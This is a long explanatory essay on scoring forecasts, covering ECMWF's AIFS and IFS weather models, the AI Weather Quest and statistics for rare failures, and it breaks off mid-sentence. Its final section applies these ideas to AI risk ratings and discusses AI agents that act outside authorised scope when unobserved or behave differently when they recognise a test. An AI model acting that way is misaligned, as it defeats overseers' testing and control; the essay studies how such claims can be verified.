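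| Significance | A coloured frame at the 99.7 percent level; a grey cell if the difference misses the 95 percent level |

To find out whether version 2 is better at predicting temperatures in Europe five days ahead, a reader can find the row for temperature at two metres, then the group of cells for Europe, then the fifth lead time. If the cell for root-mean-square error is blue and has a frame, version 2 had a smaller error and the difference is unlikely to be luck. She should then check the same cell in the lower half, which scores the forecasts against weather-station measurements.

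A single coloured cell is weak evidence that the two versions differ. The upper half has 18 rows of variables, and with 11 regions and ten lead times that makes up to 1,980 cells for one score. If the two versions were equally good, about 99 of these would pass the 95 percent test by chance, and about six would pass the 99.7 percent test. Chance results also tend to cluster, because a forecast that misplaces one storm gets the pressure, temperature and wind wrong together. The evidence is stronger when a colour persists across many levels and regions and appears in both halves.

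The lower half is also the fairer comparison, because it scores both versions against the same stations and weather balloons. In the upper half, ECMWF scored version 2 against analyses from the new edition of its physics model, Cycle 50r1, but scored version 1.1 against slightly different analyses from the previous edition.

Forecast activity measures how much a forecast varies around normal conditions. Purple cells mean the new version is more active and green cells mean it is less active. Neither is good or bad in itself, but if a version's errors and activity both fall, some of its improvement may come from predicting weather closer to normal.

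### The current margin over the physics model

Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS typically has errors 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of IFS in the medium range, which extends to 15 days ahead. The errors are smaller for most variables, both near the ground and higher up. For comparison, an upgrade to IFS in November 2024 improved its medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent. For the ensemble's scores above the surface, this was the largest gain from any single upgrade since 2011.

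Forecasters also express one model's lead over another in days. AIFS is about 10 percent better than IFS for rain, which is equivalent to a lead of half a day to a day, so its six-day rain forecast is about as good as an IFS forecast for five to five and a half days ahead. For large-scale atmospheric flow, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) puts the lead of machine-learning forecasts at about a third of a day. IFS has a similar lead over the physics-based models of other weather centres.

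These leads can shrink. IFS now scores slightly better on the upper atmosphere than Pangu-Weather, one of the models whose results first drew attention to machine learning in forecasting. Haiden and colleagues find that the gap between machine-learning and physics-based forecasts tends to narrow unless developers retrain on recent analyses. In October 2025 ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee, which represents its member states, noted that AIFS and several similar models had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. Developers can retrain a model to recover its lead, but the new version has no record.

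AIFS has little or no advantage in some respects. Its grid cells are about 31 kilometres across, compared with 9 for IFS. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics model indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to other parts of the Earth system. AIFS's advantage in predicting wind is also smaller over complex terrain than over flat ground.

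### Analyses and observations as truth

ECMWF scores many of its forecasts against analyses, which have a value for every grid cell, including those over oceans and deserts with few instruments. This can inflate AIFS's scores, because AIFS was trained on analyses and starts its forecasts from them. Scores for AI Weather Quest entries trained on ERA5 can be inflated in a similar way.

Suppose the analyses are always one degree too warm over a remote plateau, and there are no thermometers there to reveal the error. A model that reproduces the error will get a perfect score there, while one that predicts the true temperature will appear to be one degree too cold.

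Changing the data treated as truth can change how forecasts rank. Haiden and colleagues compared two-day forecasts of tropical winds about 1.5 kilometres above the ground. ECMWF doesn't lead when each centre is scored against its own analysis, but it has the smallest overall error when they are scored against observations. They explain that smooth analyses and forecasts can reduce the error, and that smoothness is less of an advantage against observations.

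Observations are independent of the model's training, but they measure something slightly different from what the model forecasts. A station records the temperature at one point, while an AIFS cell covers almost 1,000 square kilometres and may include a valley, a lake and a hill. ECMWF adjusts temperatures by 0.65 degrees for every 100 metres of difference in height between the station and the model's ground, so a station 300 metres below the model's ground gets a correction of about two degrees. A simple height correction cannot account for a sea breeze or for cold air that collects in a hollow.

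This mismatch makes real improvements look smaller. Suppose an old model's typical error for the average temperature of a cell is 1.2 degrees, a new model's is 1.0, and the station typically differs from the cell average by 1.5 degrees for reasons that neither model can predict. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

- old model: √(1.2² + 1.5²) = 1.92 degrees
- new model: √(1.0² + 1.5²) = 1.80 degrees

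The new model is 17 percent better at predicting the cell average, but only 6 percent better when judged by the station.

AIFS still forecasts temperature better than IFS when both are scored against station observations, which is stronger evidence than its lead against analyses. If anything, its coarse grid should put it at a disadvantage against stations. The advisory committee noted that AIFS was particularly good in calm, stable winter weather, when IFS's temperature forecasts have systematic errors.

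AIFS can beat IFS, the physics model whose products it was trained on, because it learned from analyses that observations had pulled back towards the actual weather, not from old forecasts. *Machine Learning in NWP* (Magnusson, 2025), an evaluation by ECMWF staff, concludes that AIFS reduces some of IFS's systematic errors but remains limited by the quality of its training data. ECMWF is working on adding observations to the training.

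### Why squared error rewards blurred forecasts

AIFS Single learned by minimising its mean squared error. This favours blurred forecasts whenever the outcome is uncertain.

Suppose a storm will drop 50 millimetres of rain on one of five towns, each equally likely. A forecaster who predicts 50 millimetres for one town and none for the others has a four-in-five chance of being wrong. A wrong pick produces two errors of 50 millimetres, one for the town she picked and one for the town that got the rain, so her expected mean squared error is 800. A forecaster who predicts 10 millimetres everywhere always scores (40² + 4 × 10²)/5 = 400.

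The second forecast has half the error, but it describes weather that cannot happen. The same ratio holds generally. If a quantity has variance σ², the expected squared error is σ² when the forecast is the average and 2σ² when it is one outcome drawn at random from those that could happen.

A score for ensembles avoids this problem. In this example, an ensemble that gives each town a one-in-five chance of 50 millimetres has a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 8, compared with 16 for the blurred forecast. Each member can show a realistic storm, and the differences between members show the uncertainty. ECMWF trained its ensemble version of AIFS with a form of the CRPS.

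A forecast can score well on a storm's position and central pressure even if blurring has weakened its winds. Two days before Storm Éowyn struck Ireland and Britain in January 2025, AIFS Single placed the strongest winds more accurately than the physics-based IFS did, and it predicted a similar central pressure. But its strongest winds reached only 33 metres per second, compared with 46 in IFS. The force of wind on a wall grows with the square of its speed, so the stronger wind would push almost twice as hard.

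Evaluators can detect blurring by dividing the number of times a model predicts an event by the number of times it occurs. In the five-town example, the blurred forecast predicts some rain in all five towns when it falls in only one, so the ratio is 5. For rain above 20 millimetres, the ratio is 0. Moldovan and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they checked the pre-operational AIFS against European stations for 2023. The model predicted less than a millimetre of rain too often and more than 10 millimetres much too seldom. They suspect that smoothing and the coarse grid both contributed.

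That version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, which developers usually hide by setting those values to zero afterwards. ECMWF instead built a minimum of zero into the network during training. This also largely corrected the excess of light rain, perhaps because the network no longer had to hit exactly zero to predict a dry day.

AIFS looks better on large weather patterns when judged by forecast activity, which is how much forecasts vary. Magnusson measured this for six-day forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, roughly five and a half kilometres up. The variation was 124 metres in the analyses, 121 in IFS and 120 in AIFS. It was 110 in the average of an ensemble, which is blurred by the averaging. AIFS lost activity mainly in features with wavelengths below about 2,000 kilometres, so its lead on the largest patterns can't owe much to forecasting too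 little variation.

Blurring may still help AIFS indirectly. In IFS, a misplaced area of heavy rain releases heat in the wrong place, and the error can spread to much larger scales within days. AIFS's smoother rain may disturb the larger pattern less. Magnusson leaves open whether this effect or smaller systematic errors explcain most of AIFS's advantage. AIFS's successive forecasts for the same day also change less than those of IFS. Users like this consistency, but it doesn't establish accuracy, since a forecast of the long-term average would never change.

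Some faults hardly affect the main scores, so ECMWF's evaluators also had to look at the forecasts themselves, much as the CASP assessors inspected protein structures by eye. They found block-shaped patterns in the ensemble's clouds, implausible snow, and a problem over mountains that seems to develop after the tenth day. They keep public lists of known problems for both AIFS and IFS.

Machine-learning models can still predict some real extremes. Before Storm Boris flooded parts of central Europe in September 2024, AIFS predicted extraordinary rainfall for the region, though its map was too smooth to show the local peaks.

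### Tropical cyclones

The difference between the two kinds of accuracy is clearest in forecasts of tropical cyclones. AIFS predicts a cyclone's track substantially better than IFS does, but it usually makes the cyclone too weak, and its intensity errors are larger. A coastal authority that relied only on the track scores might warn the right towns but underestimate the storm's strength.

AIFS's coarse grid is probably part of the reason, since a cyclone's strongest winds may occupy a ring no more than a few grid cells wide. After ECMWF gave its ensemble a finer grid, IFS's intensity errors improved significantly relative to those of forecasts from the older ERA5 system. A network trained largely on ERA5 has also learned from many cyclones that are weaker in the gridded data than they were in reality.

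Cyclone scores also depend heavily on the season. In 2025, IFS's average position error three days ahead fell below 150 kilometres, its lowest ever. ECMWF compared this with forecasts from the ERA5 system, which stays unchanged, so its errors show how hard each year's weather was to predict. Relative to ERA5's errors, IFS's had been roughly constant for several years. The record was therefore due partly to more predictable storms and partly to earlier upgrades.

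ECMWF made these comparisons on its own models. A warning service such as the US National Hurricane Center, which re-estimates each storm's track and strength after the season, is better placed to judge independently.

### A sealed contest for weeks three and four

Most of AIFS's record is for forecasts up to two weeks ahead. At longer range, the starting conditions matter less, and a forecast may be no better than the long-term average. ECMWF began the AI Weather Quest on 14 August 2025 to test machine-learning forecasts at this longer range.

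Every week, teams submit the probabilities that near-surface temperature, sea-level pressure and rain will fall in each fifth of their historical range, for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. The forecasts use a grid with points 1.5 degrees apart. ECMWF scores temperature and rain over land only, and updates the leaderboards every Friday.

A ranked team must use the same model in all 13 weeks, so it cannot skip weeks that look difficult or switch models after a bad score. Teams still have one small advantage, because each may enter up to three models and the ranking uses its best one.

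The rule excluded most entrants. In the first period, September to November 2025, 35 teams entered 60 models and submitted forecasts from 41 to 52 of them each week. *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 qualifying models in that period and 18 of 66 in the second. ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025) describes the 13 as teams, which is probably right, because ECMWF later counted 39 qualifying models over both periods, more than the combined 31.

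That later count comes from *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026), which reports that five models beat the long-term average at both ranges in the first period and seven did in the second, which covered December to February. More than half of the 18 qualifying teams in the second period would therefore have done better, at one or both ranges, by submitting a 20 percent chance for every fifth. According to ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026), the seven successful teams included ECMWF's own and groups from the United States and China.

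The successful teams did not beat the average by much. In the second period, the LP team, from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, came second for week three and third for week four. ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) gives the team's ranked probability skill scores alongside those of ECMWF's physics model.

| Variable | LP, days 19–25 | Physics model, days 19–25 | LP, days 26–32 | Physics model, days 26–32 |
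|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rain | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

Averaged over the three variables, LP improved on climatology by about 7 percent for week three and 3.5 percent for week four. That is similar to the skill of 0.08 in the earlier example, where a team correctly gave the fifths probabilities between 10 and 30 percent. The winning team, MicroEnsemble, finished just above LP according to ECMWF (2026), so its overall improvement on climatology was probably not much larger.

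Both teams started from ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. LP estimated the recent average error at each place and subtracted it from the temperature and pressure forecasts. It then blended probabilities from the corrected and uncorrected versions. Its method for rain uses fewer than 100 lines of additional code and runs in less than ten seconds on an ordinary computer.

MicroEnsemble, led by Microsoft, combined two more elaborate corrections. One is a neural network that adjusts a whole ensemble. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) describes the other, which uses recent observations, the historical range and the forecasts themselves to learn how to correct systematic errors.

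MicroEnsemble's model, MicroDuet, significantly outperformed ECMWF's physics model for every variable at both ranges over the first two periods. The best model that didn't use a physics-based forecast as a guide clearly beat ECMWF's model only for rain. Talib and colleagues conclude that models of this second kind need further development before they can reliably beat the physics models. This is more cautious than the verdict after the first period, when ECMWF found the average of the AI models ahead of the average of the physics models on every variable.

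The choice of physics-based baseline also matters a lot. In MicroEnsemble's own tests on 2024, ECMWF's raw temperature forecasts for week three had a skill of −0.076, while the team's neural network had 0.189. In the contest's second period, the physics model in LP's comparison scored 0.062 for the same variable. The years differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a raw physics forecast is clearly too easy to beat. MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest* makes the stronger claim that MicroDuet has twice the skill of ECMWF's forecasts after ECMWF's usual corrections. It adds that in the second period, MicroDuet was the only model to beat a combination of six agencies' physics models for all three variables.

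Results from Fahamu, a Kenya-based team, show that a model's record at one range can be a very poor guide to its skill at another. The team ran ECMWF's AIFS ensemble, which was designed for forecasts of up to 15 days, out to week three. Its pressure forecasts beat climatology in eight of the ten weeks for which it reported scores. But its rain forecasts had skill scores between −1.00 and −1.45, meaning their error was more than twice climatology's every week. The same ensemble was better at predicting rain within its normal range. One likely cause is that its rain amounts weren't calibrated to the historical fifths, which other teams also found difficult.

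### What improved during the first year

More models beat the long-term average as the contest went on. At the end of the first period, ECMWF attributed this to model development, noting that three models had kept stable scores throughout, so the weather had not become easier to predict. This was a sensible check, but it could not show whether existing models had improved or new ones had joined.

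A member of the contest's advisory board asked ECMWF to separate the effect of new entrants from improvement in established models. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reports that new entrants accounted for much of the increase. Among models that had taken part in at least 80 percent of the weeks, the number with positive skill stayed fairly stable. Skill was particularly strong during recent heatwaves and the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event, a large shift in Pacific temperatures that affects weather around the world. The first year therefore gives little evidence that competing made established models much better.

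By the end of that year, the contest had attracted more than 45 teams, according to ECMWF (2026). ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* names CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for March to May 2026. CMAandFDU, a joint team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, also came second in the first period, so its results are less likely to be luck.

Three of the six outside board members at the August 2026 meeting have been involved with competing teams (MicroEnsemble, CMAandFDU and Fahamu). The scores come from fixed formulas and public code, so board members have little opportunity to favour their teams' forecasts. But they also advise on future rules and benchmarks, where their ties to teams could matter more.

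ECMWF's case studies leave more room for judgement. After the second period, it examined three cold spells from January 2026 and praised how one of its own AIFS models forecast them. Choosing cases because they turned out cold can favour a model that predicts cold too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. The same model also scored well across the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, so a bias towards cold is less likely to explain its success in these cases.

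The second year will add forecasts of tropical storm days and the Madden–Julian Oscillation, along with scores for separate regions. ECMWF also plans to include an average of the data-driven models as a benchmark. Each team would then have to show that its forecasts add something to what the others already provide.

### ECMWF's case for using AIFS

Bröcker and colleagues warn that evaluations of both AI and physics-based forecasts have covered a few years at most, and that people should treat conclusions from them with caution. Thousands of forecasts from one year are much less informative than they seem, because they share a few large-scale conditions. A year without a strong El Niño, for example, can't show how well a model handles one.

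They recommend statistical methods such as bootstrapping, in which evaluators repeatedly resample the existing record and see how much the result changes. If a model leads in almost every sample, a few lucky weeks probably don't explain its lead. But the method can only reuse weather already in the record. Extreme events pose the same problem, and Bröcker and colleagues want benchmarks to include specific tests on windstorms, cyclones and heatwaves.

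ECMWF relied on a public trial of more than a year, lower errors than IFS for most variables, and a growing list of known faults, rather than waiting for decades of results. Its advisory committee welcomed the information about AIFS's performance and characteristics, which was meant to help users decide how far to trust the system.

ECMWF also kept its physics model, IFS, running, which made the decision less risky than replacing it. AIFS still depends on IFS, because each AIFS forecast starts from an analysis that IFS helped produce. Forecasters can also compare the two models. In a case like Storm Éowyn, they could use AIFS for the position of the strongest winds and IFS for their speed.

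## How strong a claim a scored record can support

ECMWF had about 2,000 public forecasts from AIFS before the model entered regular service. That is plenty for estimating the model's average error, but much weaker support for claiming that a serious fault almost never occurs, even if none of the forecasts had that fault.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, so one result doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

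(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 100 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 percent. Testers can't rule out that the system fails one time in 50, because such a system has a 13 percent chance of passing all 100 trials. To support a claimed failure rate of one in a million at the same confidence level, they need about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

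Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. The limit it gives is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be zero.

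*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits can compound the pessimism. Suppose engineers watch for 20 different faults in the same 1,000 trials and see none. The limit for each fault is 0.3 percent. The limit for all 20 together is also 0.3 percent, because no trial had a fault of any type, but adding the separate limits would give 6 percent.

### Telling two rare-event forecasts apart

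It also takes a long scored record to show which of two forecasters is right about a rare event. Suppose one puts the daily chance of a flood at 0.1 percent, the other puts it at 1 percent, and the first is right. A day without a flood is 0.999/0.99 = 1.009 times as probable under the first forecast, so it shifts the odds toward that forecast by less than 1 percent. A day with a flood is ten times as probable under the second, so it shifts the odds tenfold toward the wrong forecast.

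These ratios multiply from day to day, so it is easier to add their logarithms. In units of natural logarithms, called nats, the average gain for the correct forecast is

0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) = 0.0090 − 0.0023 = 0.0067 nats a trial.

A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 requires ln 20, or about 3 nats, of evidence. At an average of 0.0067 nats per trial, that takes about 445 independent trials on average. The average gap between the two forecasters' logarithmic scores is also 0.0067. Switching to another proper scoring rule wouldn't reduce the number of trials needed, because the likelihood ratio already uses everything in the record that bears on which forecaster is right.

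A run of 332 days without a flood would be enough, and the correct forecaster has about a 72 percent chance of getting one. But a single flood cancels the evidence from about 254 dry days.

| True rate | Rival forecast | Average trials for 20-to-1 evidence | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 445 | 15 months |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,700 | 27 years |
| One in a million | One in 100,000 | 447,000 | 1,200 years |

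CASP, with about 100 targets every two years, would need roughly nine years to collect 445.

### Why the real numbers are larger

Results on neighbouring days are not independent, since a storm or a heatwave can last for most of a week. Suppose the correlation between one day's result and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further day. Then n days give about as much information as n × (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = n/3 independent days, so getting the equivalent of the 445 independent trials would take more than 1,300 days.

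Protein predictions aren't independent tests either. The 96 units that CASP scored in 2020 came from only 52 structures, and a program that gets one protein wrong will probably get its close relatives wrong too.

Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 language model responses may contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials, because requests may come from the same user or depend on earlier turns of the same conversation. Suppose 100 users supply 20 responses each, and any two responses to the same user have a correlation of 0.3. The standard correction divides 2,000 by 1 + 19 × 0.3, which gives an effective sample of about 300 independent trials. If none of the 2,000 responses failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be around 1 percent, compared with 0.15 percent if the responses were independent.

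Releasing a new version of a model also weakens its existing record as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that a long run without failures afterward seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't. ECMWF replaced AIFS's first regular version after only about six months. The old record still provides some evidence about the new version if the two are similar. Zhao recommends stating, with any claim about reliability, which version it covers and which changes would require a new assessment.

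### The argument that testing is not enough

Littlewood and Strigini wrote when aircraft makers were beginning to trust software with controls that must not fail. The usual requirement for such systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

They asked what an observer with no other information could conclude from t₀ hours of operation without a failure. If failures arrive at a constant unknown rate, the probability of surviving another t hours is

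t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can give the system only an even chance of another 1,000. To give it an even chance of a billion hours, she must first watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

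Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't save testers enough time, because frequent faults show up first and the rest become steadily harder to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

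Engineers could also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every team, so versions tend to fail on the same ones. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that testing can refute independence but can't establish it at such low failure rates, because shared failures could be too rare to appear in a century of tests and still happen far too often. Weather models trained on ERA5 can also fail together, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

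The obstacle is the number of trials, so the speed of testing matters. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input a day could meet the same requirement after 1.3 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini agree in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. Fast computers help less with testing weather forecasts, because a blind test of a ten-day forecast still takes ten days.

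### What prior evidence can add

The even-odds result assumes that the observer knows nothing else about the system, which is rarely true. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior knowledge is especially valuable when an event hasn't happened yet, partly because different ways of representing ignorance give conflicting estimates. For example, after ten trials without a failure, two common ways of representing ignorance give expected failure rates of 8.3 and 4.5 percent.

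According to the same work, cautious upper limits can lead to worse decisions later. A hospital that has performed a new operation 30 times without a death has an upper limit of about 10 percent on the operation's death rate. If it treated that limit as the actual rate, it would reject the new operation in favour of an old one that kills 5 percent of patients, despite having no evidence that the new one is worse.

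Littlewood and Strigini accept that prior evidence should count, but doubt that anyone has enough of it. In a simple case of their model, an observer who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without a failure, but can test it for only 1,000, must already believe it has an even chance of running for 999,000. Such belief could come from the record of the company's methods. If ten earlier products made in the same way all met the requirement, and the observer had no other information, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that it won't. Combining this record with a failure-free test helps, but they don't expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

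*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to use prior evidence without claiming more than it supports. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, then finds the worst conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general formula for the chance that a system will not fail on its next demands (the occasions when it has to act).

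Suppose the assessor can defend a 90 percent probability that the system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and nothing else. Before any tests, the worst-case chance that the system gets through the next 1,000 demands without failing is 81 percent. If it passes 1,000 independent tests, the formula gives a worst-case chance of 88 percent for the next 1,000 demands, while the ignorant observer would say 50 percent. The 88 percent figure assumes that the other 10 percent of her belief is on a failure rate of about 8 in 10,000. A system that bad would have a fair chance of passing the tests and would probably fail soon afterwards. Further testing can't raise the worst-case chance above 90.5 percent, because she never claimed a failure rate lower than one in 10,000.

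This method also usually assumes that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor drops this assumption and has little prior evidence, her worst-case confidence can eventually fall as the system passes more tests. This is because a system that isn't quite good enough could also pass many tests in a row if its results are strongly correlated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a case where assuming independence gives nearly the same answer as the cautious analysis. How much the assumption matters therefore depends largely on what the assessor can rule out before testing starts.

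### Arguments from design

Engineers can also design a system so that nobody has to measure an extremely small failure rate directly. *Design for Validation* states the principle that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains Bev Littlewood and John Rushby's example of a system with two channels. The main channel does the whole job, and a much simpler backup handles only the critical part. The backup is simple enough that engineers may be able to show it has no faults. If the main channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and the backup has a one-in-100 chance of containing any relevant fault, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. About 3,000 demands without a failure could support the figure for the main channel, whereas testing the whole system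 as a black box would take about 300,000. Multiplying the two figures is safe only if the assessor's doubts about the two channels are independent, and a mistake in the channels' shared specification could undermine both.

ECMWF built a minimum of zero into AIFS's rain forecasts, so we know from the design, without running millions of trials, that the network can't predict negative rainfall. But we can't tell from this minimum whether the network will predict rain in the right place.

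Another option is to rely less on the software. Under guidelines for British nuclear power in the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Plants had to get the rest of their safety from separate mechanisms.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini say that how much an assessor can claim, and with what confidence, depends on the system and the available evidence, and they deny having set a fixed numerical limit. They still think an assessor cannot show that a system meets some requirements until it has been in use. The proposed protection system for a new British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred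 times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B 20 years earlier.

### Future cases must resemble the scored ones

All the calculations above assume that future cases come from the same mix as the scored ones. Software engineers call this mix the operational profile. Zhao gives an example of how much the mix can matter. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. A user whose questions are 80 percent of the first type should expect about 84 percent of the answers to be right, and a user with the opposite mix should expect about 62 percent.

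If assessors know the mix of requests, they can correct for a test that doesn't match it, and even use the mismatch to save work. Suppose a dangerous failure is possible only on one type of request, which makes up one request in 10,000. A test of 3,000 such requests without a failure limits the rate to 0.1 percent within that type, and therefore to one in 10 million overall. Sampling requests at random would take 30 million trials to support the same limit. But the shortcut works only if assessors know how common the dangerous requests are and are right that the others are harmless.

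No correction can make up for types of cases that are missing from the test. If one future case in 1,000 is of an untested type, the system might fail on every case of that type, so the upper limit on its failure rate can't go below 0.1 percent, even after 3 million trials without a failure. A weather record without a strong El Niño has this gap, and so does a test of an AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

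### When a good average can hide a disaster

Suppose one weather model's temperature forecasts are always off by 1 degree. A second model's are off by 0.9 degrees, except for one in 10,000 that is off by 30. The second model has both a smaller average error (0.903 degrees versus 1) and a smaller mean squared error (0.90 versus 1). The comparison of AIFS versions used 180 forecasts from each. A sample of that size from the second model would have less than a 2 percent chance of including even one of the large errors.

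An electricity company that uses the forecasts every day may be right to prefer the second model, because small savings on 9,999 days can cover the loss on one bad day. But 9,999 smooth landings don't make up for a plane crash. If a single failure is intolerable, the claim has to be about how often that failure happens. An average score is the wrong evidence for this because it mixes the failure with thousands of minor errors.

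The number of uses matters too. A failure rate of one in a million sounds negligible to a person who uses a service once, but at that rate a service with 10 million uses a day would fail about ten times a day.

Zhao recommends counting failures by severity instead of combining them into a single score. For example, he proposes accepting a customer-support system only if the 95 percent upper limit on its rate of serious failures in billing conversations is below 2.5 percent. About 120 independent conversations without a serious failure would meet that standard. This method becomes impractical for the worst harms, because the rarer a failure must be, the more failure-free cases are needed to show that the system meets the limit.

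## Where the procedure fails for claims about an AI's dispositions

Testers could in principle make up for a shortage of cases by running more tests, but that wouldn't solve the other problems with claims about what an AI system would do. One example is a claim that any company would like to make about an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use accounts with little supervision: "This model will not act outside its authorised scope when it could do so unnoticed."

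For comparison, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, the safety document that the company published with the model on 24 July 2026, describes a test similar to CASP's. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus's protein shell. Opus 5 estimated the probability that each would assemble correctly, and could submit its answers to Dyno only once. Its answers matched the laboratory results better than those of an existing protein model used as the baseline.

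The claim about authorised scope does much worse on the seven steps.

| Step | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Holds in part | A developer could state it precisely, but published ratings don't |
| Secure the answers | Fails for the cases that matter most | Nobody can observe conditions that never arise |
| Seal the predictions | Holds in part | A developer can seal a forecast, but the model may recognise the test |
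| Choose the score and the baseline | Holds in part | Proper scores work for incidents that people can count |
| Appoint independent judges | Holds in part | Outsiders do some of the testing, with the developer's permission |
| Publish every result | Holds in part | Developers publish a lot, but they decide what to withhold |
| Decide what the record supports | Fails for "will not" | The model may never have met the condition, or may have recognised the test |

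### Ratings that no outcome can contradict

Anthropic publishes a rating for misalignment risk, the risk that a model will act on aims its developers did not intend. It rated this risk "very low" for Opus 5. The rating covers "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable. Anthropic is worried about AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and conceal it. Such a system might take actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe".

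That describes a kind of outcome but no particular event, and the section of the card that gives the rating doesn't state a period or probability for the outcome. The rating stands if nothing bad happens, and it can stand even if something does, because unlikely events sometimes occur. An action that raised the odds of a later catastrophe might also leave nothing to observe.

Anthropic is more exact about capabilities. In the same card, it counts a score on a set of virology questions as notable if the score reaches the experts' average of 0.221, and Opus 5 scored 0.59.

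The words "very low" have also covered different levels of risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk from the company's models to be very low, though not fully negligible. Anthropic later called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for previous models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) again described the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models in the same line. If "very low" meant one chance in 10,000 at first and one in 1,000 later, the risk would have risen tenfold while the label stayed the same.

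The rating moved to "low" last summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a single model released with two sets of safeguards, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Events can therefore influence the rating, but Anthropic decides by how much, and nobody can calculate how inaccurate the earlier rating was.

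Anthropic has even revised a past risk rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's February report rated a risk as very low, and the company now rates the risk at that time as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report that made the change, explains that the rating covered known types of chemical and biological weapons and that the filters had been missing for eleven months. Anthropic was honest to correct the rating, but it did so because it discovered its own mistake, without any outcome forcing the correction.

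A developer could publish something like this instead:

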